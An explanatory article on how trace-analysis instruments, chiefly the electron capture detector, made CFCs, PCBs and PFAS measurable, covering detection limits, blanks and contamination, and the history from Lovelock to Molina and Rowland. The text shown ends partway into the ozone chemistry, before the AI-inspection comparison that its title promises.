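# Instruments that made invisible industrial pollutants detectable, and what comparable tools for inspecting AI systems would require

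## What it takes to detect a pollutant at trace levels

Trace analysis measures substances that make up a tiny fraction of a sample, often less than a millionth. Three kinds of industrial pollutant had spread widely before chemists could measure them reliably at such levels: chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in air, lead in seawater, and per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) in human blood. CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The English scientist James Lovelock found one of them, CFC-11, in the air of western Ireland with an electron capture detector, which registers molecules by the free electrons they remove from a steady current. *The Saga of the Electron-Capture Detector* (Ettre and Morris, 2007) dates the discovery to the summer of 1967, while *Methane and Chlorocarbons in the Earth's Atmosphere* (Rowland, 1985) dates it to 1970. The first published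 report was *Atmospheric Fluorine Compounds as Indicators of Air Movements* (Lovelock, 1971). Lead reached the oceans from smelters and leaded petrol. In the early 1960s, the geochemist Clair Patterson and his colleagues measured it in seawater with a mass spectrometer, which identifies and counts ions by their ratio of mass to charge. PFAS are a family of persistent fluorinated compounds. In the 1960s, Donald Taves used chemical separation and a fluoride measurement to find an unexplained form of fluorine in his own blood. Chemists at the manufacturer 3M published a method for measuring individual PFAS in blood by mass spectrometry in 2001.

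Trace concentrations are measured in parts per billion (ppb) or parts per trillion (ppt), by volume for gases and by mass for liquids and solids. One ppb is 1,000 ppt. A litre of water weighs a kilogram, or a trillion (10^12) nanograms, so 1 ppt in water is one nanogram per litre. According to Ettre and Morris, Lovelock found about 50 ppt of CFC-11 on clear days in Ireland, or fifty molecules of it in every trillion molecules of air.

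### From the sample to a number

A trace measurement starts with sampling, and a sampling mistake usually can't be corrected later. From 1977 the chemist F. Sherwood Rowland and his group monitored CFCs and similar gases around the world with two-litre steel canisters, each with a single steel valve. They emptied the canisters of air before leaving, opened them in remote places such as Alaska, Fiji and New Zealand, and brought the samples back for analysis. The group avoided grease, rubber rings and pumps as far as possible, because these can release or absorb trace gases.

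Blood serum, the liquid part of clotted blood, needs different precautions. In *Compound-Specific, Quantitative Characterization of Organic Fluorochemicals in Biological Matrices*, the 3M chemists Hansen, Clemen and colleagues kept their samples away from both Teflon and glass. Teflon is a fluorinated material that can interfere with the analysis and raise the result. Glass could lower the result because PFAS in a watery solution can stick to it. The chemists used polypropylene tubes, shook half a millilitre of serum with a solvent that drew the PFAS out, evaporated the solvent and dissolved what remained in methanol.

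The extract is still a mixture, and many detectors would give one signal for all of it. Chromatography separates the components in time. A stream of gas or liquid carries the mixture through a narrow tube called the column, whose lining or packing holds some substances back more than others. Each substance leaves the column after its own delay, the retention time, and a detector records a series of peaks. A bigger peak means there was more of that substance.

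Gas chromatography carries the sample in an inert gas, so it suits substances that vaporise easily, such as CFCs. Liquid chromatography uses a solvent pumped under pressure and suits those that don't, such as PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonate), the PFAS that the 3M chemists found at the highest levels. A single run can measure several substances. Rowland's group designed its procedure to measure methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent, and got equally good measurements of carbon tetrachloride and two CFCs from the same air.

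A detector's selectivity is how strongly it responds to the target substance compared with others. The electron capture detector, placed at the end of the column, responds strongly to many molecules that contain chlorine and barely at all to most hydrocarbons. This makes it very good at finding CFCs in air, but the chemist still has to infer from the retention time which compound produced a peak.

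A mass spectrometer gives more information about a molecule's identity. It turns molecules into ions (electrically charged particles), sorts them with electric or magnetic fields, and counts the ions at each mass-to-charge ratio. PFOS produces an ion of mass 499. Other molecules can produce ions of the same mass, so the 3M chemists used tandem mass spectrometry, which selects ions of one mass, breaks them up and measures a fragment.

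Measuring a pollutant more selectively can mean accepting a weaker signal. The PFOS fragment of mass 80 can give a stronger signal than the one of mass 99. But in tissue from some animal species, Hansen and colleagues found an unidentified substance that produced a signal at the same two masses as PFOS, 499 for the intact ion and 80 for the fragment. Although the substance turned up rarely, they based their PFOS figures on the mass-99 fragment.

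A detector puts out a current or a count, which chemists convert into a concentration using calibration standards, which are samples of known concentration. If a 10 ppt standard gives a peak area of 2,000 and a 20 ppt standard gives 4,000, a sample with a peak area of 3,000 contains 15 ppt, provided that the sample and standards lost the same share of the substance before reaching the detector. To keep these losses similar, Hansen and colleagues put their standards through the same extraction as their samples. They ran a set of standards before and after each batch and checked the calibration every five to ten samples. They still considered their results accurate only to within 30%.

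The remaining step is to confirm the substance's identity. For most of their compounds, Hansen and colleagues required the retention time to match that of a standard to within 2%, and the relative sizes of at least two fragments to match to within 20%. They also concentrated an extract from one serum sample thirtyfold and measured the masses on a more precise instrument. The measured masses agreed with the expected values to within five parts per million. One compound, PFOSA, was so scarce that they could follow only one of its fragments in routine runs. Trace work generally has this difficulty, because the lowest levels, where it is easiest to misidentify a substance, also provide the least signal for checking its identity.

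### The detection limit

Repeated measurements of the same sample give slightly different readings, and even a sample that contains none of the substance often doesn't read exactly zero. The detection limit is the smallest amount that a method can reliably distinguish from none, so it depends on how much confidence is required. For water testing in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency's *Definition and Procedure for the Determination of the Method Detection Limit* (2016) defines the limit as the lowest measured concentration that a laboratory can say with 99% confidence differs from the result for a blank. A blank is a sample that should contain none of the substance, which laboratories test to detect any contamination they introduce themselves.

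The better-known half of the procedure uses samples with a small known addition, called spikes. The laboratory takes clean water, adds the substance at typically two to ten times the limit it expects, and puts at least seven such samples through every step of the method. It then calculates the standard deviation of the results, s, which measures how widely they scatter. For seven samples:

detection limit = 3.143 × s

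In an invented example, seven samples of water spiked at 10 ppt give readings of 9.1, 10.4, 8.7, 11.2, 9.8, 10.9 and 9.9. Their mean is 10.0 and their standard deviation is 0.91, so the detection limit is 3.143 × 0.91, or about 2.9 ppt.

The multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution, which statisticians use when they have to estimate scatter from a few measurements. If readings of a sample containing none of the pollutant scattered around zero as widely as the seven spiked samples scattered around 10, only about one in a hundred would exceed the limit by chance. With a hundred replicates the multiplier falls to 2.365, because the estimate of the scatter is much more reliable. EPA estimates that a limit based on seven samples is uncertain by roughly a factor of two either way, so the 2.9 ppt in the example could be as low as about 1.5 or as high as about 5.8.

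Hansen and colleagues used this seven-spike procedure to calculate limits of 1 to 3 ppb for their four compounds. They then analysed a sample spiked at the calculated limit to check whether the method worked at that concentration.

That check was worth making because the calculation assumed that blanks would read zero, and they often didn't. In *Overview of the Method Detection Limit (MDL) Revision 2*, a set of EPA slides, Hanley (2018) concedes that laboratories often couldn't measure a substance at the stated limit in an actual sample. Hanley also concedes that the old procedure ignored how commonly the substance turns up in blanks, even in well-run laboratories. EPA changed the calculation in its *Clean Water Act Methods Update Rule for the Analysis of Effluent* (2017), which took effect that September.

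Laboratories now also calculate a second limit from at least seven blanks. When every blank gives a numerical reading, this limit is the mean of the readings plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which for seven blanks is again 3.143. The official detection limit is the higher of the two. Suppose the laboratory in the example also runs seven blanks, with readings of 3.1, 4.6, 3.8, 5.2, 4.0, 2.9 and 4.4 ppt. Their mean is 4.0 and their standard deviation 0.82, so the second limit is 4.0 + 2.6 = 6.6 ppt. The detection limit has more than doubled, although the instrument's sensitivity has not changed. EPA's question-and-answer page *Method Detection Limit* explains that the calculation was changed because, as detectors improve, contamination from the laboratory and its supplies can matter more than the instrument's sensitivity.

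The same page also says that many laboratories had been running their seven spikes right after a service, when all the consumable parts were new, and so reported best-case results. The revised procedure requires laboratories to spread the first set over at least three separate days, then run new spikes in every quarter they use the method.

### Two ways to be wrong

A laboratory can miss a pollutant if its method's detection limit is too high. The air Lovelock measured in Ireland contained 50 ppt of CFC-11, so a method with a limit of 1 ppb would have found none on any day of that summer. The level rose about threefold when the air was hazy but stayed far below 1 ppb. Repeating the measurement would have given the same wrong result and made it seem more certain.

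A laboratory can also make the opposite mistake and report contamination that it introduced itself. Hansen and colleagues found low levels of PFOS and of PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid, a closely related compound) in the Teflon liners of the jar caps they used for storing chemicals, so they stopped using the liners. They also rinsed blood bags, syringes, needles and collection tubes with methanol to check for the same compounds, and found none.

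In the 1970s contamination was the main obstacle to measuring fluorine in blood. Guy, Taves and Brey (1975), in *Organic Fluorocompounds in Human Plasma*, state that the blank (the fluoride measured when no plasma is present), not the instruments, limited the sensitivity of their method. They burned plasma (blood with the cells removed) to ash to free the fluorine bound to carbon. Room air made the blank higher and more erratic, so they piped air into the furnace from outside the building. Their blanks for ashed samples still ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 nanomoles of fluoride. An average portion of plasma held roughly 3 nanomoles of the fluorine they were looking for, so the highest blank was about half the amount they were trying to measure.

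Chemists can subtract the blank from the sample, as Guy and his co-workers did. This works if the contamination is steady. If it varies, subtraction removes only the average, and the result can be worthless once the blank is larger than the true content of the sample. In the invented example below, a laboratory repeatedly tests the same water, which contains 2 ppt, and adds between 5 and 15 ppt of contamination each time.

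| | Monday | Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True content of the sample (ppt) | 2 | 2 |
| Contamination of the sample (ppt) | 15 | 6 |
| Reading for the sample (ppt) | 17 | 8 |
| Reading for the blank (ppt) | 6 | 14 |
| Sample minus blank (ppt) | 11 | −6 |

Monday's answer is more than five times too high and Tuesday's is impossible. A laboratory that ran no blanks would be worse off in one way, because it would report 17 ppt and 8 ppt with no sign that anything was wrong. A better detector wouldn't help, because it would only measure the contamination more precisely. Making the blank both small and constant does help, which is why Guy and colleagues redistilled their water and purified their acids to get "uniformly low" blanks.

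A suitable blank can also be hard to find. Ideally, a blank for human serum is human serum without the pollutant, but Hansen and colleagues could not find any with less than 1 ppb of it. They used rabbit serum instead, a reasonable but imperfect substitute.

### Why "not detected" does not mean "absent"

A detection limit controls false alarms but does much less to prevent misses. If the first laboratory, whose limit is 2.9 ppt, tests a sample containing exactly 2.9 ppt, its readings will scatter above and below the true value. About half the time, the reading will fall below the limit and the laboratory will report "not detected" even though the substance is there. Misses become rare only when the concentration is well above the limit.

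This is why a report of "not detected" needs to state its detection limit. In earlier work, Guy and colleagues had found no unexplained fluorine in the blood of eleven kinds of animal, and they gave their limit as 0.3 micromoles per litre, or about 6 ppb of fluorine. Their human samples averaged about 26 ppb, so the animals could have carried up to about a fifth of the human level undetected. They later used cattle plasma as a blank, and at first they found none there either. When they removed the ordinary fluoride, which had been interfering with the measurement, they detected a trace. They could still show that it did not behave like the main compound in human plasma, so their comparison still held, but a flat statement that cattle had none would have been false.

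Even a sensitive method can miss a pollutant. The substance may have stuck to the glass, most of it may have been lost in extraction, or it may not be among the compounds the method looks for. Hansen and colleagues looked for four compounds, and a fifth could have been present in every sample without appearing in their results. They recommended also measuring all the fluorine bound to carbon, to find out how much of it the four compounds accounted for.

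Sometimes nobody has run a test. Manufacturers have made some PFAS since the 1950s, but few people documented them in environmental samples until the early 2000s. ITRC's *Emerging Health and Environmental Concerns*, guidance from a coalition of US state regulators, says this is because testing was not widely available before then. The lack of earlier reports is therefore very weak evidence that the water was clean.

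## How the electron capture detector works

The electron capture detector is a small metal chamber with a radioactive source that keeps a weak electric current running through it. The current falls further as more of an electron-capturing substance enters the chamber. Lovelock developed the detector in stages between about 1948 and 1959, during medical research. Chemists first reported using it on pesticide residues in 1961, several years before he measured CFCs with it.

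### From the radioactive source to the peak

The chamber typically holds between 0.3 and 2 millilitres of gas, according to *Standard Practice for Use of Electron-Capture Detectors in Gas Chromatography* (1996), a guide from the American standards body ASTM. Lovelock's original radiation source was strontium-90. Manufacturers soon changed to tritium and now nearly always use nickel-63. All three give off beta rays, fast electrons that knock other electrons loose from molecules of the carrier gas, leaving positive ions behind.

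The carrier gas is usually nitrogen, or argon with 5 to 10% methane. Collisions with the gas slow the loose electrons enough for other molecules to capture them. A voltage, usually below 100 volts, draws the electrons to a positive electrode. This flow, called the standing current, is between 1 and 30 nanoamperes in the simplest version of the detector. At 10 nanoamperes, about 60 billion electrons reach the electrode every second.

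Suppose that some CFC-11 now comes out of the column. Each molecule has one carbon atom, one fluorine and three chlorines, and it breaks apart when it captures an electron:

CFCl3 + electron → CFCl2 + Cl⁻

Some other compounds keep the electron without breaking. Either way, the current falls because the charge is now on an ion, which moves much more slowly than a free electron. A chloride ion, for example, is about 65,000 times heavier than an electron. The ion usually meets a positive ion, and the two charges cancel, before it can reach the electrode. Many detectors also apply the voltage only in pulses of a microsecond or less, which is long enough to collect the electrons but not the heavy ions.

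The current recovers as the last of the CFC-11 leaves the chamber. The recorder draws the dip upside down, as a peak. Unlike other ionisation detectors, this one measures a loss of current rather than a gain. This limits its signal, because the current can't fall any further once a compound has taken every free electron.

Crawford (1985), in *Effect of sampling parameters on analysis by tandem cell gas phase coulometry*, a master's thesis at Montana State University, derives an equation for the fall in current, in electrons per second:

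fall in current = E × F × C / (1 + φLT)

C is the number of molecules of the compound in each millilitre of gas and F is the flow in millilitres per second, so F × C is the number of molecules arriving each second. E is the fraction of them that capture an electron. The denominator corrects for electrons that positive ions or impurities would have captured anyway before they reached the electrode. L is the rate of those losses, T is the time between voltage pulses, and φ, a number between 0.5 and 1, describes how the electrons build up between pulses. Under fixed conditions the denominator is the same for every compound, but E can differ enormously.

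### Why the response varies so much between compounds

E depends on how quickly a molecule captures an electron compared with how long it stays in the chamber. In Crawford's example of a strongly capturing compound, the chamber contains about 100 million free electrons per millilitre, and the compound's capture rate constant is about 2 × 10^-7 millilitres per molecule per second. Multiplying the two gives a rate of 20 captures per second, so a molecule captures an electron after about a twentieth of a second on average. At a flow of 60 millilitres a minute, gas stays in a one-millilitre chamber for one second, so nearly every molecule captures an electron.

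If the gas in the chamber is well mixed, as Crawford's model assumes, then

E = kNt / (1 + kNt)

where k is the rate constant, N the number of free electrons per millilitre and t the time in the chamber. The first row of this table uses Crawford's figures, and the others are invented compounds that capture electrons more slowly.

| Rate constant k (mL per molecule per second) | Fraction that captures an electron |
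| --- | --- |
| 2 × 10^-7 | 95% |
| 2 × 10^-9 | 17% |
| 2 × 10^-11 | 0.2% |
| 2 × 10^-13 | 0.002% |

Real compounds cover a similar range, with responses that ASTM says span about seven powers of ten. It gives rate constants of 1.1 × 10^-7 for CFC-11, 2.8 × 10^-7 for carbon tetrachloride and 3.1 × 10^-7 for the pesticide DDT. A compound with many halogen atoms (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine) can give a million times the response of a plain hydrocarbon. A compound with two chlorine atoms gives about a thousand times the hydrocarbon's response, and esters and ethers give only about ten times.

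In an early demonstration, published in the 1960 paper that introduced the detector, Lovelock and his co-author ran the same mixture of eight compounds through two detectors. LCGC North America's *Selectivity and Sensitivity* (2022) reproduces the two traces. An older argon-based detector responded more strongly to the hydrocarbon, fluorobenzene and benzene with one chlorine atom. The electron capture detector gave its strong signals for the benzenes with two or three chlorine atoms.

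A compound's structure is only a rough guide to its response, however. Quinones, for example, contain no halogens but capture electrons readily. Heating the detector increases the response to compounds that break apart when they capture an electron and reduces it for those that don't. Over a range of 300°C, a compound's response can change by several orders of magnitude.

The electron capture detector responds to substances that capture electrons, whether or not they are toxic. It detects oxygen and some steroids, and it barely registers toxic compounds that don't capture electrons. Lovelock overstated its selectivity in *How I invented the electron capture detector*, an interview recorded in 2001, when he called it "uniquely sensitive to nasty things" and said that it detected nothing else.

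This means that an analyst can't compare the amounts of different compounds by peak area alone. If a compound from the first row of the table and one from the third gave peaks of equal area, the sample would contain nearly 500 times as much of the third-row compound. ASTM therefore requires a separate calibration for every compound of interest. An analyst can't convert a peak into an amount without first identifying the compound that produced it.

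Preparing those calibration standards is difficult. Crawford diluted pure gases into flasks of clean nitrogen. Repeated samples agreed to within 1%, but Crawford did not trust the absolute concentrations. The compounds stuck to the flask walls and came off again, so the concentration in the gas could keep changing for several days.

### Counting electrons instead of using a standard

In 1971 Lovelock, with R. J. Maggs and E. R. Adlard, described a method that could do without standards for some compounds. If every molecule captures exactly one electron, the number of missing electrons equals the number of molecules. The area of the peak, which is current multiplied by time, gives the total missing charge, Q. With M as the compound's molecular weight:

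mass in grams = Q × M / 96,500

The number 96,500 is the charge, in coulombs, of one mole of electrons, which is why chemists call the method coulometric. CFC-11 has a molecular weight of 137.4, so a peak with an area of one billionth of a coulomb corresponds to 1.4 picograms (1.4 × 10^-12 grams). Five millilitres of air with 50 ppt of CFC-11, the level Lovelock found on clear days in Ireland, contain about that much. A ten-second peak of this area would lower a standing current of 10 nanoamperes by an average of 1%.

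Some molecules pass through without capturing an electron, and Lovelock and his colleagues corrected for them with a second, identical detector placed after the first. Suppose the first peak has an area of 80 and the second an area of 16. The second is a fifth of the first, so a fifth of the molecules must have escaped the first detector. The 80 is therefore 80% of the full count, which is 80 / 0.8 = 100. The correction works badly for compounds that capture electrons weakly, because the two peaks are nearly equal. Crawford calculated that when the second peak is 90% of the first, the relative error in the corrected count is 128 times the error in measuring the peak areas.

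The method also requires that the products of the first capture not capture more electrons, and that neither the compound nor the electrons be lost in side reactions that the calculation leaves out. Crawford judged that some chlorine and bromine compounds could meet these conditions but that methyl iodide probably could not.

In early tests, Lovelock's group got accurate results for sulphur hexafluoride, a gas that captures electrons very strongly. Lovelock and his colleague Watson then measured CFC-11 to within 5% with several detectors, using standards made in a huge dilution chamber. But Crawford found a fault when two detectors ran in series. The corrected result should not have depended on the time between voltage pulses, but it fell as the pulses came faster. Crawford ruled out the electronics, which were accurate to about 1%, and found no sign that the electrode was collecting negative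 ions. Changing the flow, temperature and concentration could reduce the effect but not remove it.

Crawford then tried the method on outdoor air, sampled from a university roof in Bozeman, Montana, on three days in September 1984. The CFC-11 results were 209 to 211 ppt, against an expected 210. The carbon tetrachloride results were 144 to 154 ppt, against an expected 126, and Crawford could not tell whether the method was at fault or the local air contained extra carbon tetrachloride. The CFC-11 agreement is impressive, but the expected value came from other people's atmospheric measurements, and Crawford used the pulse interval that had worked for Lovelock in 1971, when a shorter interval would have given a lower result.

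*Studies and Speculations on an Alternative Mechanism for the Response* reports that some detectors at raised pressure have given more signal than one electron per molecule allows, which the classical theory also fails to predict. Electron counting is therefore a useful check on calibration standards for a few well-behaved gases, including CFC-11, but it can't replace standards in general.

### An invention in four stages

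Ettre and Morris divide the invention into four stages, none of which began with concern about pollution. Around 1948 Lovelock was working at Britain's Common Cold Research Unit, which wanted to know whether draughts cause colds. Existing instruments couldn't measure such slight air movements, so he built an anemometer in which moving air disturbed a slow drift of ions. He got the radium for it by scraping luminous paint off a wartime aircraft's gauges. The instrument worked, but cigarette smoke and tiny amounts of halocarbons (carbon compounds containing halogens) also disturbed it. Lovelock didn't know why, and nobody else was interested.

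In 1951 Lovelock moved to the National Institute for Medical Research in London, where he needed to analyse the fats in cell membranes. Archer Martin and Tony James were developing gas chromatography in a nearby laboratory. Their detector was not sensitive enough and was too complicated for most chemists, so Martin suggested that Lovelock invent a better one. Lovelock copied a design from Shell's laboratories that used strontium-90. Shell's chemists had used hydrogen or helium as the carrier gas, but the institute considered hydrogen too dangerous and helium too expensive, so Lovelock used nitrogen and got poor results.

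Lovelock remembered that the anemometer had been sensitive to voltage, and turned the voltage down. Supposedly pure samples now produced dozens of large peaks, at times that didn't match the compounds he had injected. He had made an electron capture detector without recognising it, and the peaks came from traces of electron-capturing impurities.

Then he injected a sample dissolved in carbon tetrachloride, which chemists regarded as an unreactive solvent. The current dropped to zero and stayed there for weeks, whatever he tried. He understood only much later that carbon tetrachloride is one of the strongest electron capturers known. A rubber seal between the column and the detector had soaked up some of the vapour and was slowly releasing it. Lovelock shelved the detector and published nothing about it. Ettre and Morris date this episode to about 1955, although Lovelock's *Significant scientific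 contributions by James Lovelock* gives 1956 as the year of the invention.

The third stage began when the institute ran out of nitrogen and Lovelock used argon instead, at a higher voltage. He got large peaks for nearly everything in the sample. Radiation gives argon atoms extra energy, and these atoms then ionise other molecules, which raises the current. The argon detector, which went on sale in 1958, was the general-purpose instrument he had been trying to build. It led S. R. Lipsky, who was studying fatty acids involved in heart disease, to invite him to Yale.

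At Yale, Lovelock had time to return to the compounds that had wiped out the current. The new device was a thousand times more sensitive to these molecules than the argon detector, according to the chemist Andrea Sella in *Chemistry World*. Lovelock and Lipsky submitted their paper in May 1959, and it appeared in January 1960. They proposed using the detector mainly to identify types of compound, by raising the voltage until each peak disappeared and then reversed. Ettre and Morris observe that the paper doesn't mention the detector's special sensitivity to certain chemical groups, even though its chromatograms show it.

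### What limits the detector

The detector is accurate only over a narrow range of concentrations. A compound that captures many of the free electrons leaves fewer for the molecules that follow, so each extra molecule has a smaller effect. In the two older operating modes, ASTM advises keeping the fall in current below about a quarter of the standing current. The highest concentration the detector can measure accurately is then only about 100 times the lowest. Above that, its readings are too low, and the chemist has to dilute the sample and run it again.

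In a later design, electronics hold the current steady by sending voltage pulses more often when electrons become scarce, and the pulse rate is the signal. This extends the range to between 1,000 and 10,000. Even so, the detector is suited only to very small amounts. IUPAC's *electron capture detector*, an entry in the international chemistry union's glossary, gives an upper limit generally below one part per million.

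Oxygen also captures electrons. Less than 10 parts per million of oxygen in the carrier gas can cut the standing current by more than half, and the ions it forms can react with the compounds being tested. Laboratories pass the gas through filters that remove oxygen and water, and avoid plastic or rubber parts that could let vapours in. Air is a fifth oxygen, so a chemist testing an air sample also needs a column that separates the oxygen from the CFCs.

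Contamination can build up slowly as material from the column or from dirty samples condenses inside the chamber. This lowers the standing current and makes the detector less sensitive, so calibrating once is not enough. Nicholas Snow, who wrote the LCGC North America article, has seen the smell of cigarette smoke shift a modern detector's signal, much as it shifted the anemometer's in the 1940s.

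### Pesticides, *Silent Spring* and PCBs

Work on instruments to measure chlorinated pesticides had already begun in the mid-1950s, particularly at the chemical companies Dow and Shell, according to *Detecting chlorinated hydrocarbon residues* (2012). Dow's scientists joined a gas chromatograph to a mass spectrometer, while Shell's applied highly sensitive detectors to trace analysis. British scientists from Shell presented the first pesticide residue results obtained with the electron capture detector in Montreal in August 1961, and staff of the US Food and Drug Administration followed in Washington that October. Instrument companies began selling the detector around the end of the year. In summer 1962, one of them ran an advertisement headlined "Have you ever seen a picogram?" that showed a single pesticide peak.

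Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which brought the harm done by pesticides to wide public attention, also came out in 1962. Ettre and Morris show that its data did not come from the detector. Carson relied on investigations from the 1950s that used other methods, as the book's more than 500 references make clear. *Detecting chlorinated hydrocarbon residues* adds that she did not discuss how to measure residues routinely and probably didn't know that the new instruments existed. Many later accounts nevertheless say that the detector supplied her data, including Lovelock's own in the 2001 interview and a tribute published by the Marine Biological Association (2023). In Ettre and Morris's view, the detector instead proved afterwards that her conclusions were right.

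The detector's weakness at identifying compounds mattered when chemists found another group of chlorinated chemicals, polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), in the same animals. PCBs are industrial compounds that were used at the time in electrical insulation, hydraulic oils, paints and plastics. Sören Jensen, a chemist at the University of Stockholm, was analysing samples for DDT when unknown substances appeared on his chromatograms, according to Stockholm University's *In Memoriam*. He identified them as PCBs in 1966.

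An electron capture detector could not have identified PCBs on its own, because they capture electrons much as DDT does and leave the column at similar times. ASTM's rate constant for the most heavily chlorinated PCB is 4.3 × 10^-7, slightly higher than DDT's. A retention time helps only if the chemist already suspects a particular compound and has a standard of it for comparison. Nobody was looking for the substances Jensen was studying, so he used a mass spectrometer, whose readings did not depend on a guess about the substances' identity.

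New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* (1966) says that Jensen then detected PCBs in some 200 pike from different parts of Sweden, in an eagle found dead near Stockholm, and in hair from himself, his wife and their five-month-old daughter. He concluded that the baby had received them through her mother's milk. He also tested eagle feathers that a museum had been preserving since 1880, and the earliest in which he detected PCBs were from 1944. Older feathers may have contained amounts too small for him to detect, but the result suggests that the contamination had been building for about two decades before anyone identified it.

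The discovery also cast doubt on some pesticide measurements. *Identification of polychlorinated biphenyls in two bald eagles* (1970) warns that gas chromatography is extremely unreliable for identifying pesticides when PCBs are present, unless the chemist separates the two groups first. Chemists had no reason to do this before 1966, so some of the residues they reported as pesticides may have been partly PCBs.

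## How chlorofluorocarbons were found throughout the atmosphere

Lovelock began measuring CFCs to find out where summer haze came from. At Bowerchalke, his village in southern England, an east wind in summer sometimes cut visibility to a few hundred yards. He thought the haze smelt like the smog he knew from Los Angeles, but friends at the Meteorological Office thought it was agricultural. As Lovelock explains in *Measuring the atmosphere*, an interview recorded in 2001, he needed to find something in the hazy air that could only have come from industry. He chose CFCs because they have no natural source and came mainly from cities. They did not cause the haze, and he was not particularly worried about them. According to the Science Museum Group's *Gas chromatograph made by James Lovelock*, people at the time believed CFCs were inert and harmless.

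When haze next reached Bowerchalke, the air contained three times as much CFC as the clear air before it. Lovelock found the same threefold rise in western Ireland and concluded that the smog came mainly from holiday traffic in southern France and Italy. But the clear Irish air, which had just crossed the Atlantic, still contained about 50 parts per trillion of CFC-11. Either the gas was drifting over from America, or it was building up everywhere because nothing removed it.

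Historians date the Irish measurements to either 1967 or 1970, and 1970 fits the published record better. Lovelock's 1971 paper cites a 1969 article, so he can't have finished the paper before 1969, and a 1967 result would have gone unpublished for nearly four years. Lovelock's own summary of his work dates the haze study to 1972, but that must be too late, because the paper was published in 1971.

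### The Shackleton voyage

A measurement far from any factory could distinguish between the two explanations. Peter Fellgett, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University, suggested that Lovelock apply for a grant to measure CFCs from a research ship, the *Shackleton*, on its way to Antarctica. The Natural Environment Research Council ran the ship, and its reviewers turned him down. Lovelock recalled thirty years later that a senior chemist had called the proposal "bogus" because CFCs would be very difficult to measure even at parts per million, and Lovelock was claiming to measure them at parts per trillion.

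The council's civil servants could not overrule the reviewers, but they could offer Lovelock a place on the ship and his fare home from Montevideo. They first sent someone to check whether his apparatus worked, which tested the claim better than the reviewers had. Lovelock built the equipment for a few hundred pounds. The gas chromatograph, now in the Science Museum's collection, weighs 3.9 kilograms and is about the size of a small suitcase.

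The ship sailed in November 1971 on a six-month voyage. Lovelock's measurements showed CFC-11 in every air sample, in both hemispheres. The level was about 70 ppt in the north and lower in the south (Rowland 1995, *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*). This difference would be expected of a long-lived gas released mostly in the north, and about 95% of CFC-11 emissions were in the northern hemisphere. Comparing where the gas was released with later measurements of the air showed that a molecule took about 15 months on average to mix from one hemisphere to the other, so a gas that broke down within weeks would mostly have disappeared before it reached the south.

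Lovelock published the results with R. J. Maggs and R. J. Wade in *Nature* in 1973. *OZ5. A Mystery Solved*, a chapter of a Lawrence Hall of Science school textbook, quotes the paper's claim that "the presence of these compounds constitutes no conceivable hazard". The chapter is not fully reliable, since it repeats the mistaken story that the detector supplied the evidence for *Silent Spring*, but the quotation fits what most people then believed about CFCs. The chapter adds that Lovelock later found the claim to be completely wrong.

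### Weighing the CFC-11 in the air

Once the gas had turned up in both hemispheres, a simple calculation could show how much of it the whole atmosphere contained. The atmosphere consists of about 1.8 × 10^20 moles of air, where a mole is a fixed number of molecules, about 6 × 10^23. A reasonable global average for CFC-11 in the early 1970s was 60 ppt, and one mole of it weighs 137.4 grams:

1.8 × 10^20 × 60 × 10^-12 = 1.08 × 10^10 moles of CFC-11

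1.08 × 10^10 × 137.4 grams = 1.5 × 10^12 grams, or 1.5 million tonnes

Manufacturers were making about 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 a year in 1972, so the air held about five years' output at that rate. Production had been growing quickly, so recent years made up much of the total ever made. Rowland describes the amount in the air as roughly comparable to that total. Lovelock had already compared tonnages in 1971 with Ray McCarthy, who ran the CFC laboratory at DuPont, the largest producer. According to the Lawrence Hall of Science, both men were surprised that their figures were about the same.

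If nearly all the gas was still there, very little could have broken down. An invented example shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that manufacturers released 1.5 million tonnes evenly over ten years, or 0.15 million tonnes a year, and that the gas has an average lifetime of T years. The amount left at the end, in millions of tonnes, is

0.15 × T × (1 − e^(−10/T))

| Average lifetime | Left in the air (million tonnes) | Concentration (ppt) |
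| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.15 | 6 |
| 10 years | 0.95 | 38 |
| 50 years | 1.36 | 55 |
| 100 years | 1.43 | 58 |
| No removal | 1.50 | 61 |

A reading near 60 ppt would rule out a lifetime of one year, even if the production figures were badly wrong. It could not distinguish a lifetime of 50 years from no removal at all unless the chemist knew both the concentration and the total release to better than 10%. Neither was known that precisely, because an error in the calibration standard would change the calculated tonnage by the same percentage, and some of the CFC-11 was still inside refrigerators and other products. From the comparison, Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina concluded only that CFC-11 must last more than 10 years and the related compound CFC-12 more than 30.

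### What the chemistry added

Rowland, who worked at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements at a workshop in Florida in January 1972, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' research profile of him. Rowland recalled that the speaker proposed CFC-11 as a tracer of air movements because it was so unreactive. He wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. In 1973 he added the question to his yearly proposal to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had paid for his work on radioactive tracers since 1956. The commission agreed, provided that he took some of the money from his radioactivity research. Molina joined the group later that year and chose the CFC problem from several that Rowland offered him, though neither man had much experience of atmospheric chemistry.

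They started with the three processes that remove most gases from the lower atmosphere. Sunlight breaks up only molecules that absorb the wavelengths that reach the ground, and CFCs are transparent to these. Rain washes out molecules that dissolve in water, but CFCs barely dissolve. Hydroxyl, a highly reactive fragment of water, attacks almost any molecule with a carbon-hydrogen bond, but CFC-11 and CFC-12 have none. The ocean didn't look like a major sink either, because the few available measurements suggested that the surface water was already in balance with the air.

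The remaining process that could destroy CFCs was absorption of short-wave ultraviolet light. Laboratory work had shown that CFC-11 absorbs ultraviolet below about 220 nanometres, and Molina and Rowland extended the measurements. Oxygen and ozone block this light from the lower atmosphere, so a CFC molecule is exposed to it only after drifting up to about 25 or 30 kilometres. At 30 kilometres it would survive for about a month on average, but very little of the gas is that high at any one time, so molecules released at the ground last for decades. Molina and Rowland calculated an average lifetime of 40 to 55 years for CFC-11 under most of their assumptions about how fast air mixes upwards, and 75 to 150 years for CFC-12.

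The ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule. Almost every such atom then reacts with ozone, in a cycle of two steps:

Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

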